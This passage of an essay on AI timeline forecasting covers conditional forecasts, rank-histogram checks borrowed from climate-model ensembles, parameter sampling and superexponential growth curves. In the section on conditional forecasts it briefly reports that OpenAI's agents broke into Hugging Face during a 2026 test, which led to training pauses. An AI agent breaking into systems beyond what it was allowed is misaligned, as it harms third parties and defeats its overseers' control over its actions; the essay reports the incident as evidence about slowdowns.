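| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | — | — | — | — | — | No | Essay |

Survey results are hard to match to structural possibilities because respondents can give the same year for different reasons, and the median doesn't show those reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that also asked panelists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Answers to such questions could show which possibilities respondents had in mind.

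Six questions with two answers each allow 64 combinations, so most are bound to be missing from the table, but some gaps are more interesting than others. LeCun thinks AGI needs a new architecture, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research, but nobody in the table combines the two views. If both are right, progress with present methods could stall, and automated researchers could find the new architecture within a year or two. AGI might then come early, after the sceptics had seemed correct for a while.

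Published forecasts also leave out a future in which AI far exceeds people at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics, but remains worse than people at some other tasks for decades. Someone who expects this has no AGI date to give, so a list of dates cannot include their view.

A single modelling choice can rule out part of this possibility. The AI Futures Project represents the share of coding tasks that AI can automate as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so the share reaches 100% at some finite level of ability. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the share would approach 100% without reaching it, and people would always be better at some important coding tasks. The forecasters consider that unrealistic. They may well be right, but varying only the model's other parameters will never produce a future in which people remain better at those tasks.

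The grid also omits supply shocks. Ord mentions that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, which would deprive the West of its biggest source of chips, or that a financial bubble may have burst and put today's leading AI companies out of business. Whitfill and colleagues' model could convert an assumed fall in computing power into a delay, but someone would first have to estimate the fall's size and probability.

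Only two rows of the table have a model with dates, and the table's models are less independent than the number of rows suggests. Parker Whitfill co-wrote both the compute-slowdown paper and the feedback paper, and METR staff worked on both. The two papers also share an input, the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which each new idea may be harder to find than the last. If that model describes AI research badly, the table's two quantitative arguments for caution about very fast progress would both be weaker.

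An average of dates does not reflect which views have models. LeCun's "several years if not a decade" and Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" are serious positions with stated reasons, but a compiler who includes only forecasts with a year gives them no weight. Ord's belief that growth in computing power will slow counts only to the extent that it has affected his median. A summary should therefore record, for each structural answer, whether someone has put dates on it, modelled it without dates, or only described it. Modelling a possibility makes it easier to examine but no more likely.

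### How a condition removes a possibility

Some possibilities are missing from published forecasts because forecasters exclude them by assumption. A conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumption holds, but people often leave out that assumption when they copy the forecast's date into a list.

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on AI progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes possibilities such as governments intervening to slow it. The forecasters consider this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. They also admit that their earlier forecasts were unclear, because the supplementary materials implied an adjustment for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. It is therefore hard to classify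 the January 2026 dates for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland in the inventory as allowing for such slowdowns or not.

Developers did slow down that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

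A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast for 2030, but these pauses are evidence of how a slowdown can start. Without any new law or treaty, the companies stopped some of their work because their own systems had done something alarming. More capable systems may do so more often. If they do, progress in AI makes pauses more likely, which works against the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Adding a fixed delay to every date would represent this poorly, because pauses would be most likely in the futures where progress is fastest.

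To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a summariser needs two more numbers:

chance by a given year = P(no slowdown) × P(by that year if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by that year if slowdown).

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, on the condition that nobody slows down. If there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and an automated coder would then have only a 20% chance of arriving by that date, the unconditional chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The 30% and 20% are invented, and the result depends on them. But anyone who reports the 60% without its condition is in effect assuming that a slowdown has no chance of happening or would make no difference.

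One reader of the AI Futures Project's August update asked for a matching series of forecasts about governance and policy, calling it "half the battle". The project already has part of what this would require, because its model now simulates the leading company's training run and can predict the effect of policies that limit computing power. That would help with the last term in the formula, but somebody would still have to estimate how likely such a policy is. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for conditional forecasts directly. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the acceleration of AI and its effects on society if several hypothetical events happened.

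The dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's own panel have a different condition. The panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

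| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Rough unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the panel's median date of 2050 corresponds to about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. Plotting 2050 alongside forecasts that allow for AGI never arriving makes the panel's median look seven or eight years too early.

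The multiplication is only rough because the median of a set of products may not equal the product of the medians. Each panel in the table below has three experts. Both panels contain the same three chances of AGI before 2100 and the same three conditional chances by 2050, but the experts who hold them pair them differently.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | Panel A: by 2050, if before 2100 | Panel A: overall | Panel B: by 2050, if before 2100 | Panel B: overall |
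|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 54% |
| Second | 80% | 30% | 24% | 30% | 24% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 48% |

Both panels would publish medians of 80% and 50%, and a reader would multiply them to get 40%. But the true median chance by 2050 is 30% in one panel and 48% in the other. Calculating the true median requires multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median, so a reader would need the individual answers.

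The institute's definition also requires that the system be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A system that a company built but withheld for safety reasons would not count. A decision not to release a system could therefore delay AGI under this definition without delaying the technology.

### When an empty cell deserves attention

A cell may be empty because the future it represents is implausible, in which case nobody needs to forecast it. Forecasters have limited time and spend it on the futures they consider likely. For example, nobody in the table predicts that the supply of chips will collapse and AI will still automate all research within a year.

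Giving every cell some probability for the sake of completeness would also be a mistake, because the result would depend on how the compiler drew the grid. If "slowdown" and "no slowdown" get equal shares, a slowdown has a probability of 50%. If the compiler splits "slowdown" into slowdowns by companies, by governments and by treaty, and gives each of the four entries an equal share, the probability of a slowdown rises to 75%.

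An empty cell is poor evidence that informed people have considered the possibility and rejected it. Few groups build detailed models, a small number of funders pay for much of the work, and people with certain views are less likely to publish. A compiler can find better evidence by looking for a forecaster who gave a reason for leaving the possibility out, since readers can judge that reason. The AI Futures Project gave one when it left out a future in which people always remain better at some coding tasks, saying it thought that future unrealistic.

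It excluded slowdowns for a different reason. The forecasters thought a forecast without them would be more informative, which doesn't show how likely slowdowns are. Whitfill and colleagues likewise exclude the possibility that AI research accelerates through better software alone. They call this assumption plausible but contestable, and say it simplifies the relation between computing power and the time horizon. Excluding a possibility for convenience is sensible in a model, but it isn't evidence against that possibility. Others take both of these excluded possibilities seriously, and a mild slowdown happened within weeks of the forecast that left slowdowns out.

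The objection is even weaker for possibilities that are not on the grid. The compiler at least thought of the empty cells. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford describes what he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when theories nobody had yet conceived fitted the evidence as well, and that later scientists accepted some of those theories. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that particles from all over a parent's body carry its traits to its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

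Ruling out the known rivals supports a theory only if the true theory is probably among those that people have considered. Physicists and biologists can at least point to a long search by many people. There are not many AGI forecasters, and they have been building detailed models for only a few years, so they have more reason to expect that they have missed something.

Stanford's argument doesn't identify what forecasters have missed, and it can't establish that any particular empty cell is likely. It also gives no probability and doesn't show whether the missing possibilities would make AGI come sooner or later, so anyone who cites it in favour of late dates needs an additional premise.

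Forecasters can allow for unknown possibilities by reserving some probability for "none of these". Halstead did something similar in August 2026 with the project's model, which gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and reduced them to 60% and 80%.

A reserve of 14% would have this effect if, in the reserved futures, an automated coder had no chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035. A reserve of 25% would have the same effect if those chances were 30% and 50%. Readers cannot distinguish these two reserves using the published numbers, although the second implies much more doubt about the model. A forecaster who keeps a reserve should therefore state its size and what they assume would happen in the reserved futures.

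Halstead expected unknown factors to make the date later. Lifland had expected the same in April 2025, and forecast a later date for the superhuman coder than his model did. He now thinks his date looks more accurate than the model's. He made a smaller adjustment in his latest forecast because the new model is better tested. Kokotajlo largely kept the model's dates for the automated coder because he knew of no other argument strong enough to move him far from them. People ordinarily reach judgements this way, but Stanford's cases call that step into question.

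One successful adjustment is weak evidence for how large a reserve should be, and most forecasters have no comparable record. Halstead's reduction of about ten points is a judgement, as a reserve of any other size would be. A reserve does stop the named possibilities from adding up to 100% by default. A participant in an online discussion criticised the Forecasting Research Institute for making this mistake in a survey, where experts had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for none of them.

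A reserve also shouldn't include possibilities that people can already name. In 2024, a forecaster might reasonably have counted a safety pause by a leading developer among the unknowns. Since the pauses of 2026, pauses need a separate column, with estimates of how likely a longer one is and how much delay it would cause.

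## Check the spread of forecasts against what happened

Some shorter-range forecasts have already come due, and their outcomes can help us, alongside judgement, decide how wide a range of forecasts should be. A single outcome reveals little, because luck can make a bad forecast right or a good one wrong. Outcomes over many questions can show whether a group's forecasts were too close together, too far apart, or wrong in the same direction. Weather forecasters check this with a rank histogram, which climate scientists have also used to debate how far to trust the spread of their models.

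### How a rank histogram works

An outcome's rank is the number of forecasts for that question that are below it. If four forecasters predict that the best score on a test will be 20%, 35%, 50% and 60%, and the best system scores 55%, three forecasts are below the outcome, so its rank is 3. The rank histogram shows how often each rank occurs over many questions.

If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the *N* forecasts, it is equally likely to land in any of the *N* + 1 positions, or ranks, among them, so the histogram should be roughly flat. The table gives invented results for four groups of four forecasters, with 20 questions per group. A perfectly flat histogram would have four outcomes at each of the five ranks.

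| Forecasts below the outcome | Spread about right | Spread too narrow | Forecasts too low | Spread too wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 1 |

The second group's forecasts are so close together that 15 of the 20 outcomes fall outside them, which gives the histogram a U shape. The third group's outcomes cluster at one end because its forecasters share a bias towards low numbers. The fourth group's forecasts are too spread out, so most outcomes fall in the middle and the histogram is dome-shaped.

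Even in the first group, eight of the 20 outcomes fall outside the range of the forecasts, as expected. If the spread is right, an outcome has a 2/(*N* + 1) chance of falling outside the range of *N* forecasts, which is 40% for four forecasts and 18% for ten. Anyone who treats the earliest and latest of ten dates as limits is therefore overconfident even then.

A chi-square test can check whether chance could explain an uneven histogram. The statistic is *T* = Σ(*n*ᵢ − *e*)²/*e*, where *n*ᵢ is the number of outcomes at rank *i* and *e* is the number expected. For the group with too narrow a spread, *T* is 10.5. If the spread were right and the 20 questions were independent, *T* would exceed 9.49 only about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the questions overlap so much that they provide only as much information as ten independent ones, *T* falls to 5.25, and the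 test no longer detects a problem.

This test ignores the order of the ranks, so it can miss a U shape or a slope. *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) therefore also tests separately for particular shapes. In the example, a test that compares only the two end ranks with the three middle ones gives a statistic of 5.1 for ten independent questions, which is above its 5% threshold of 3.84. This test would therefore still detect the narrow spread.

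A flat histogram can also hide errors. Suppose forecasters answer ten questions about coding and ten about robotics. They expect too little progress in coding, where the counts from rank 0 to rank 4 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They expect too much in robotics, where the counts are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The combined histogram is flat, with four outcomes at every rank, even though the forecasters were biased on both subjects. Compilers should therefore draw a separate histogram for each kind of question if they have enough outcomes.

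### The case that the climate models' spread was wide enough

Annan and Hargreaves (2010), in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, challenged the common view that the spread of the CMIP3 climate models was too narrow. People held that view partly because the average of the models stopped getting much closer to the observations after the first few models were included. That is a defect on the truth-plus-error reading. But if the real climate is one more draw from the same distribution as the models, it will usually be some distance from their average, however many models there are.

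The two assumptions predict different histograms. Suppose there are nine models. If each is independently as likely to be above the truth as below it, the truth falls outside their range only when all nine are too high or all nine are too low, which happens one time in 256. If the truth is one more draw, it falls outside their range one time in five. The histogram should therefore have a tall hump in the middle under the first assumption and be flat under the second. For climate sensitivity, Annan calculated a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.4 °C under the first assumption and 2.1 to 4.4 °C under the second.

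Annan and Hargreaves got enough outcomes by treating each point on a map of the Earth as a separate question. They compared the models with observations of surface air temperature, precipitation and sea level pressure, averaged over time. The histograms were nearly flat but slightly higher in the middle, so on large scales the spread was roughly right and perhaps a little too wide.

Yokohata and colleagues, who included Annan and Hargreaves, extended the test to nine variables, including several measures of radiation and clouds, and to the warming trend from 1960 to 1999. Among the models with a full ocean, none of the ten histograms differed significantly from a flat one. Among versions with a simplified ocean, one of nine did. Four ensembles made by varying the parameters of a single model did fail the same test, on two, three, six and eight variables.

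This result fits the estimate by Knutti and colleagues that an average of infinitely many models would still have about half the error of a single model. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the models around their average, and *d* the typical distance from that average to the truth. A single model's typical error is √(*d*² + *s*²), and if *d* is half of that, *d* is about 0.58*s*. The truth is then closer to the average than a typical model is, which would produce a dome. So the models can share errors that averaging doesn't remove and still have a spread wide enough to include the truth.

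A later study of the CMIP5 models, *Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles*, also found that treating the real climate as one more draw usually works better than assuming that the models centre on it. The exception was large-scale averages. The study suggests that this is because modellers calibrate their models on large-scale features, which pulls the models towards the truth on those features.

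### Why a good fit to the present may not last

That explanation points to a weakness in the test. Sanderson and Knutti (2012), in *Climate Change Projections*, note that errors in simulations of the past are probably smaller than errors in projections, because modellers can use historical records to build their models. Some processes that nobody has yet been able to observe may also occur only in a warmer world.

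Yokohata and colleagues calculated how much tuning can improve the match between models and an observation. Suppose the models have a standard deviation of *s*₁ for some quantity and the observation has an uncertainty of *s*₂. If modellers tune the models optimally to the observation, its distance from the models' average, measured in standard deviations of the models, is multiplied by *s*₂/√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). When *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equal, an observation that began two standard deviations from the average ends up 1.4 away. Tuning can therefore make a narrow ensemble look adequate on quantities modellers have already seen.

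The map also contains far fewer independent outcomes than it appears to, because neighbouring places have similar weather and similar model errors. Annan and Hargreaves first assumed 40 independent data points, then estimated about 5 by treating each model in turn as the truth. Later estimates ranged from 4 to 11, and Yokohata and colleagues used 10. With so few independent outcomes, an ensemble can pass the test even if its spread is moderately wrong.

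A good fit to the present can also be irrelevant to the future. Yokohata and colleagues describe variants of one model in which the strength of the seasonal cycle closely tracked climate sensitivity, but the same relationship did not help predict sensitivity in the CMIP3 models. They also cite a case where present behaviour did track future change across models, so the connection has to be checked each time.

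Van Oldenborgh, Doblas Reyes and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of regional climate model trends*, applied the test to change rather than to average conditions, comparing observed trends since 1950 with those in 37 CMIP5 models. The histogram for local temperature trends was flat, within the limits of chance. *decadal prediction stuff part 1* (2013), a post on Annan and Hargreaves's blog, reports a similar result, with a moderate tendency for the models to warm too much.

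But the flat histogram hid a problem, which van Oldenborgh and colleagues illustrate with the Netherlands. There, 88% of the models showed less warming than was observed, and the models with high Dutch trends had them because they warmed strongly everywhere. When the researchers measured each model's local warming relative to its own global warming, 94% of the models fell below the observed trend. By this measure, far more observations across the globe than expected fell near or beyond the ends of the models' range. The local ranges had been "large enough for the wrong reason", because the models differed so much in how much global warming they produced.

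Climate Lab Book, a website on climate research, concluded from these results that nobody should use the CMIP5 ensemble as a probability forecast of future climate. Hargreaves and Annan themselves claim less. In *Can we trust climate models?*, they defend the projection of roughly 2 to 4 °C of warming over the 21st century and some other broad patterns, but find little evidence of trustworthy predictions on fine spatial scales.

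Annan and Hargreaves were right that a spread isn't necessarily too narrow just because the average doesn't converge on the truth. Their test also gives some support to the models' spread on large scales. But it doesn't establish that the spread of projections for 2100 is right, as Yokohata and colleagues state.

AI forecasts could also pass the test only because forecasters disagree so much about the overall speed of progress. Their combined range for any one ability may include almost any outcome, yet they could all be wrong about which abilities will improve fastest. Whoever compiles the forecasts can check this by comparing each person's forecast for coding, say, with the same person's forecasts for other abilities.

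### AI forecasts that have come due

AI forecasters have one advantage over climate modellers in these tests. Someone who publishes a forecast of next year's best test score can't tune it to the result, whereas the climate tests used observations that already existed. But few important AI forecasts can be checked yet, and none of those is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14%, and the best score was 33%. The panel's median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 3.4 hours, and the longest had reached 3.1 hours by May.

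The second question is still open, but the median forecast of 3.4 hours will probably be much too low. The horizon reached 91% of that value with at least seven months of the year left. To end the year at 3.4 hours, its doubling time would have to be more than four years. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that this series doubles every 4.2 months, and at that rate the horizon would be nearly ten hours by the end of December. METR could still revise its measurements, as it did twice early in the year.

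Half of all outcomes should be above the median of a good set of forecasts, so a median that is too low doesn't prove that the panel's spread was too narrow. The rank histogram depends on how many panelists predicted more than 33%, the actual outcome. If 30 out of 100 did, the outcome was unremarkable, but if only two did, nearly the whole panel was too low. The institute's headline medians are compatible with either case, so a summary should also report the share of forecasts above and below the outcome.

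A forecaster can give probabilities as well as a central estimate, and those probabilities are a second distribution to check. Suppose every panelist's central estimate for the programming score was between 10% and 20%, but each also gave a 10% chance to a score above 33%. The outcome would be above every central estimate, and so have the highest possible rank, even though each panelist had given it a reasonable chance. The spread of the central estimates would be too narrow to represent the uncertainty, but the panelists' own probabilities might be sound.

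One can check those probabilities by recording, for each question, the probability that the forecast gave to any result at or below the actual one. For a well-calibrated forecaster, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions. In the example, the value for the programming score would be about 0.9. A single value of 0.9 is no cause for concern, but a long run of them would mean the forecaster expected too little progress.

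*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and forecast progress that was too fast. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, it first estimated that actual progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put it at about 75%. An event forecast for two years after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the forecast pace and 32 months at 75%. This is only a rough guide for *AI 2027*, because progress in the scenario speeds up once AI takes over AI research, and a delay before that point would also delay the speedup.

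We can't tell from the grading whether the forecasters' range was too narrow, because a scenario describes a single course of events and has no spread. The forecasters' medians were also somewhat later than the scenario's dates, so events could run behind *AI 2027* and still match what some of them expected. The project graded itself, so readers have reason to check the method, though it did report that its best-known work predicted faster progress than occurred, which was not the most flattering result it could have found.

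### How much these cases can support

In these cases, the panel expected too little progress and the *AI 2027* scenario described too much. A compiler who had kept only one of them, whether the panel for being large and systematic or *AI 2027* for being detailed and widely read, would have had a set that leaned in one direction on these questions. This is a modest argument for keeping different kinds of forecast on a list. It doesn't follow that the truth about AGI lies midway between the panel's forecasts and the scenario's, since they were forecasting different things.

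The evidence that the panel is biased is also weak. Even if the forecasters have no bias, two independent outcomes will fall on the same side of the median half the time, and five will do so one time in 16. The chance drops below 5% only with six or more independent outcomes.

These two outcomes aren't independent, either. One measures programming, and the tasks behind the other are mostly in software and machine learning, so a single improvement in how developers train models to write code could raise both. If the errors on two questions have a correlation of 0.8, together they provide only as much evidence as 1.1 independent questions. Ten more coding benchmarks would make the histogram look more impressive without adding much evidence. A question about robotics or the sales of AI companies would be more useful.

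The outcomes themselves can be uncertain. Yokohata and colleagues used two sets of observations for each climate variable and added random noise to the models to allow for the difference. Graders of AI forecasts need a similar allowance. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that outside evaluators often get substantially lower scores than developers report for the same models. They also say that Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking but released a substantially different one. A forecast might be right for one version and wrong for the other, so a forecasting question should specify in advance which result counts.

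Outcomes that depend on people's impressions are even harder to grade. In a 2025 METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. Today's tools are much better, but the experiment is a good reason not to grade productivity forecasts by asking people whether they feel more productive.

Benchmarks also lose their value as tests of forecasters. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models have scored in the high 80s. In 2020, a forecast of the best score in 2023 could have been badly wrong, but anyone can now predict next year's score to within a few points. Many easy questions like this would improve a forecaster's record without testing any belief about AGI.

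The greatest difficulty is that a good record of forecasting benchmark scores may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on precise, short-range questions may be poorly calibrated on vague, long-range ones. Someone could predict test scores accurately by extending recent trends and still be wrong about whether those trends lead to AGI.

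Two correlated outcomes and one graded scenario are too little evidence of skill at predicting AGI to justify giving more weight to the forecasters who did best on them. Sansom and colleagues report that, in research on climate models, weights that don't reflect the models' real skill have been found to make projections less reliable than equal weights do in some cases. A compiler can list each forecaster's results beside the forecast and leave the weights unchanged until many more are available.

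### Dates that move and dates that expire

Metaculus's forecasts of AGI can't go in a rank histogram yet, because there is no outcome to compare them with. In 2020 the site's median forecast was about 2070, and by July 2026 it had moved nearly 38 years earlier. This revision records how people's beliefs changed. It would measure the error in the 2020 forecast only if the 2026 forecast were right, and AGI could still arrive in 2070.

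Revisions contain some information about how well people forecast. If forecasters use all their evidence, they can't expect to raise a probability next month, because they would raise it now instead. Upward and downward revisions should therefore roughly balance over many questions. A long drift in one direction could mean that Metaculus users were slow to react to progress, or that AI developers kept surprising them. New users with different opinions may also have joined the site. The median alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

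Revisions towards later dates need the same caution, because a revision is not an outcome and doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and they call such changes "healthy signs" of forecasters who respond to evidence. They may be right, but the 2027 forecast will fail only if that year ends without the system it describes.

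Some older predictions have failed in this way. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2015), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would reach a human level. Sarma and colleagues report that Armstrong and Sotala found expert forecasts "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". If each generation of forecasters expects AI about as many years ahead as the last one did, there is little reason to trust a forecast just because it is new or comes from an expert.

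That is a useful warning, but it can't settle whether today's forecasts are too early. Most of the old predictions were informal and had vague targets, and nobody tracked them systematically. Today's forecasters can also consult measured trends in systems that already do much of what earlier forecasters could only imagine. Their forecasts could still be wrong, but the fact that they look about as many years ahead as the old ones did is weak evidence of that.

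Until AGI arrives, only the early dates can fail. Suppose 30 of 95 predicted dates have passed. If AGI eventually arrives as the forecasters defined it, its rank, meaning the number of predicted dates before its arrival, will be between 30 and 95. The rank could be just above 30 if AGI arrives next year, and will be 95 if it arrives after every predicted date. A compiler should record the expired dates as failures and the remaining ones as unresolved, because counting only the failures would make every set of AGI forecasts look biased towards early dates.

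## Add forecasts by design

While most AGI forecasts remain unresolved, a compiler can improve a collection by deliberately adding forecasts to it. The four main ways are to run one model many times with different numbers, change the model's equations, survey people chosen by a rule, or commission forecasts that nobody has made. Each makes part of the collection a designed sample, but only of what the designer chose to vary.

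### Vary the numbers in one model

A perturbed-parameter ensemble consists of many runs of one model, with its parameters varied according to a plan. The best-known example is climateprediction.net, which ran on volunteers' home computers when they were idle. Stainforth, Aina and colleagues reported its first results in 2005 in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*. By then more than 90,000 people in over 140 countries had registered to run a full climate model.

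The researchers varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain, such as the speed at which ice falls. They tried two or three values for each, which model developers had supplied as plausible, and often changed several parameters at once. Each run simulated 15 years to calibrate the ocean, 15 under present conditions, and 15 after a doubling of carbon dioxide. After removing faulty and unstable runs, the researchers had about 400 versions of the model, with climate sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most were close to 3.4 °C, the value for the standard version, but 4.2% were above 8 °C.

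No full-scale climate model had produced such high sensitivities before. The researchers couldn't rule out the extreme versions by comparing them with the present climate, because every version simulated it at least as well overall as some other leading models. Later evidence made such high values look very unlikely, but the experiment had shown that looking only at a group's best version can miss very different versions that fit the same observations.

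The 4.2% is not a probability, because it depends on which parameters the researchers varied. When they left out all changes to the parameter that controls how much surrounding air mixes into rising air, no version had a sensitivity above 8 °C. Leaving out changes to a different parameter raised the share to 4.9%. Stainforth and colleagues called their choice of parameters and values "relatively arbitrary" and said they could not give an objective probability distribution for sensitivity.

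They also checked whether changing one parameter at a time would have been enough. Adding up the separate effects systematically underestimated the sensitivity of versions with several changes, and more than a fifth of these predictions were off by over two standard errors. The same thing can happen in a simple AI forecast. Suppose a system's time horizon has to double ten more times and each doubling takes four months, for a total of 40 months. Needing twenty doublings instead would add 40 months, and so would a doubling time of eight months. Adding both delays to the original 40 months gives 120 months, but making both changes together gives 160.

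AI forecasters can run such experiments far more easily than climate scientists, because their models usually run quickly on an ordinary computer. The hard part is choosing the parameter ranges. With some forecasters' parameters, the *AI 2027* timelines model gave a median arrival date of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder. With those of FutureSearch, a forecasting group, it gave 2032. The difference came from the parameters alone. But varying the parameters cannot show what would happen if the equations were wrong.

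### Choose which quantity to sample evenly

Even after agreeing on a range, forecasters have to decide how to distribute the runs within it. If they spread the runs evenly, the result still depends on which quantity they spread evenly, so an even spread is not neutral. Frame, Booth and colleagues demonstrated this for climate sensitivity in *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005).

Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre. If the Earth sheds λ more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, its climate sensitivity, the warming needed to balance the energy flows again, is 3.7/λ degrees. If λ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, sensitivity is between 1.85 and 7.4 °C. Sampling λ evenly gives a median sensitivity of about 3 °C, because the middle value of λ is 1.25. Sampling sensitivity evenly over its range gives a median of about 4.6 °C.

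The choice matters as much for AI. Growth in the time horizon from 16 hours (the upper limit of METR's reliable measurements) to 167 hours (about a month of full-time work) takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. If the doubling time could be anywhere from two to eight months, the speed could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6 doublings per year. All three rows of the table cover exactly this range, with waits from about 7 to 27 months.

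| What the forecaster spreads evenly | Median wait | Chance of a wait under 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 17 months | 26% |
| Logarithm of the doubling time | 13.5 months | 41% |
| Doublings per year | 11 months | 58% |

A reader told only that a forecaster sampled doubling times uniformly between two and eight months might not notice how much that choice lengthened the predicted wait. It gives a 50% chance to doubling times longer than five months, whereas sampling doublings per year uniformly over the same range gives them a 20% chance.

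Frame and colleagues proposed sampling evenly the quantity that one wants to estimate. According to *comment on frame et al* (2006), a post on Annan and Hargreaves's blog, this rule produces contradictions. Suppose a measurement puts a positive quantity *X* at 2, give or take 0.5. Under this rule, someone estimating *X* finds a 2.3% chance that *X* is above 3, while someone estimating *X*⁴ finds a 7.8% chance that *X*⁴ is above 3⁴. These are the same event, so they must have the same probability.

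The post also objects to treating an even spread as ignorance, because an even spread expresses a definite belief that a range ten times as wide is ten times as likely. The rule still influenced the IPCC's 2007 report. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, criticises the rule as a faulty basis for the report's use of an even spread.

Annan and Hargreaves's objection seems decisive against any automatic rule. They prefer to use all the available evidence. For AI, that means starting from measured doubling times. Kokotajlo's estimate of 4 months gives a wait of 13.5 months in the example, and Lifland's 4.5 months gives about 15. Where the evidence is too thin to favour one distribution, a forecaster can publish results for two or three, as in the table, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice of distribution.

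### Change the equations

The *AI 2027* timelines model used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the length of task such a system would have to manage. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work. Both allowed for AI speeding up its own development. A program repeated the calculation many times with parameters drawn from the forecasters' ranges to produce a distribution of dates.

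The first method needs an equation for how the time horizon grows. With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time. The forecasters gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which doublings get faster even before AI helps with the research. They modeled this by making each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The table compares this curve with two alternatives if the first doubling takes four months.

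| Growth needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 doublings (about tenfold) | 12 months | 13.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |

Over the first tenfold increase, the three curves differ by only about three months, so measurements over that period could hardly distinguish them. Over a millionfold increase, they differ by sixteen years. On the curve with shrinking doublings, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on), so their total approaches 40 months but never reaches it. A forecaster who chooses this curve therefore assumes that AI will pass any time horizon within 40 months, including whatever horizon a superhuman coder requires.

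One online critic focused on this assumption, arguing that the superexponential curve had no empirical support and that the forecasters had chosen its form arbitrarily. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model would ideally include uncertainty about it. He defended the general shape on the intuition that an AI system that can do a 100-year project has probably learned nearly everything it needs for a 1,000-year one, while going from one day to ten may require new skills. He also found the critic's alternative curve less plausible. He said that without any superexponential growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be more than 10%.

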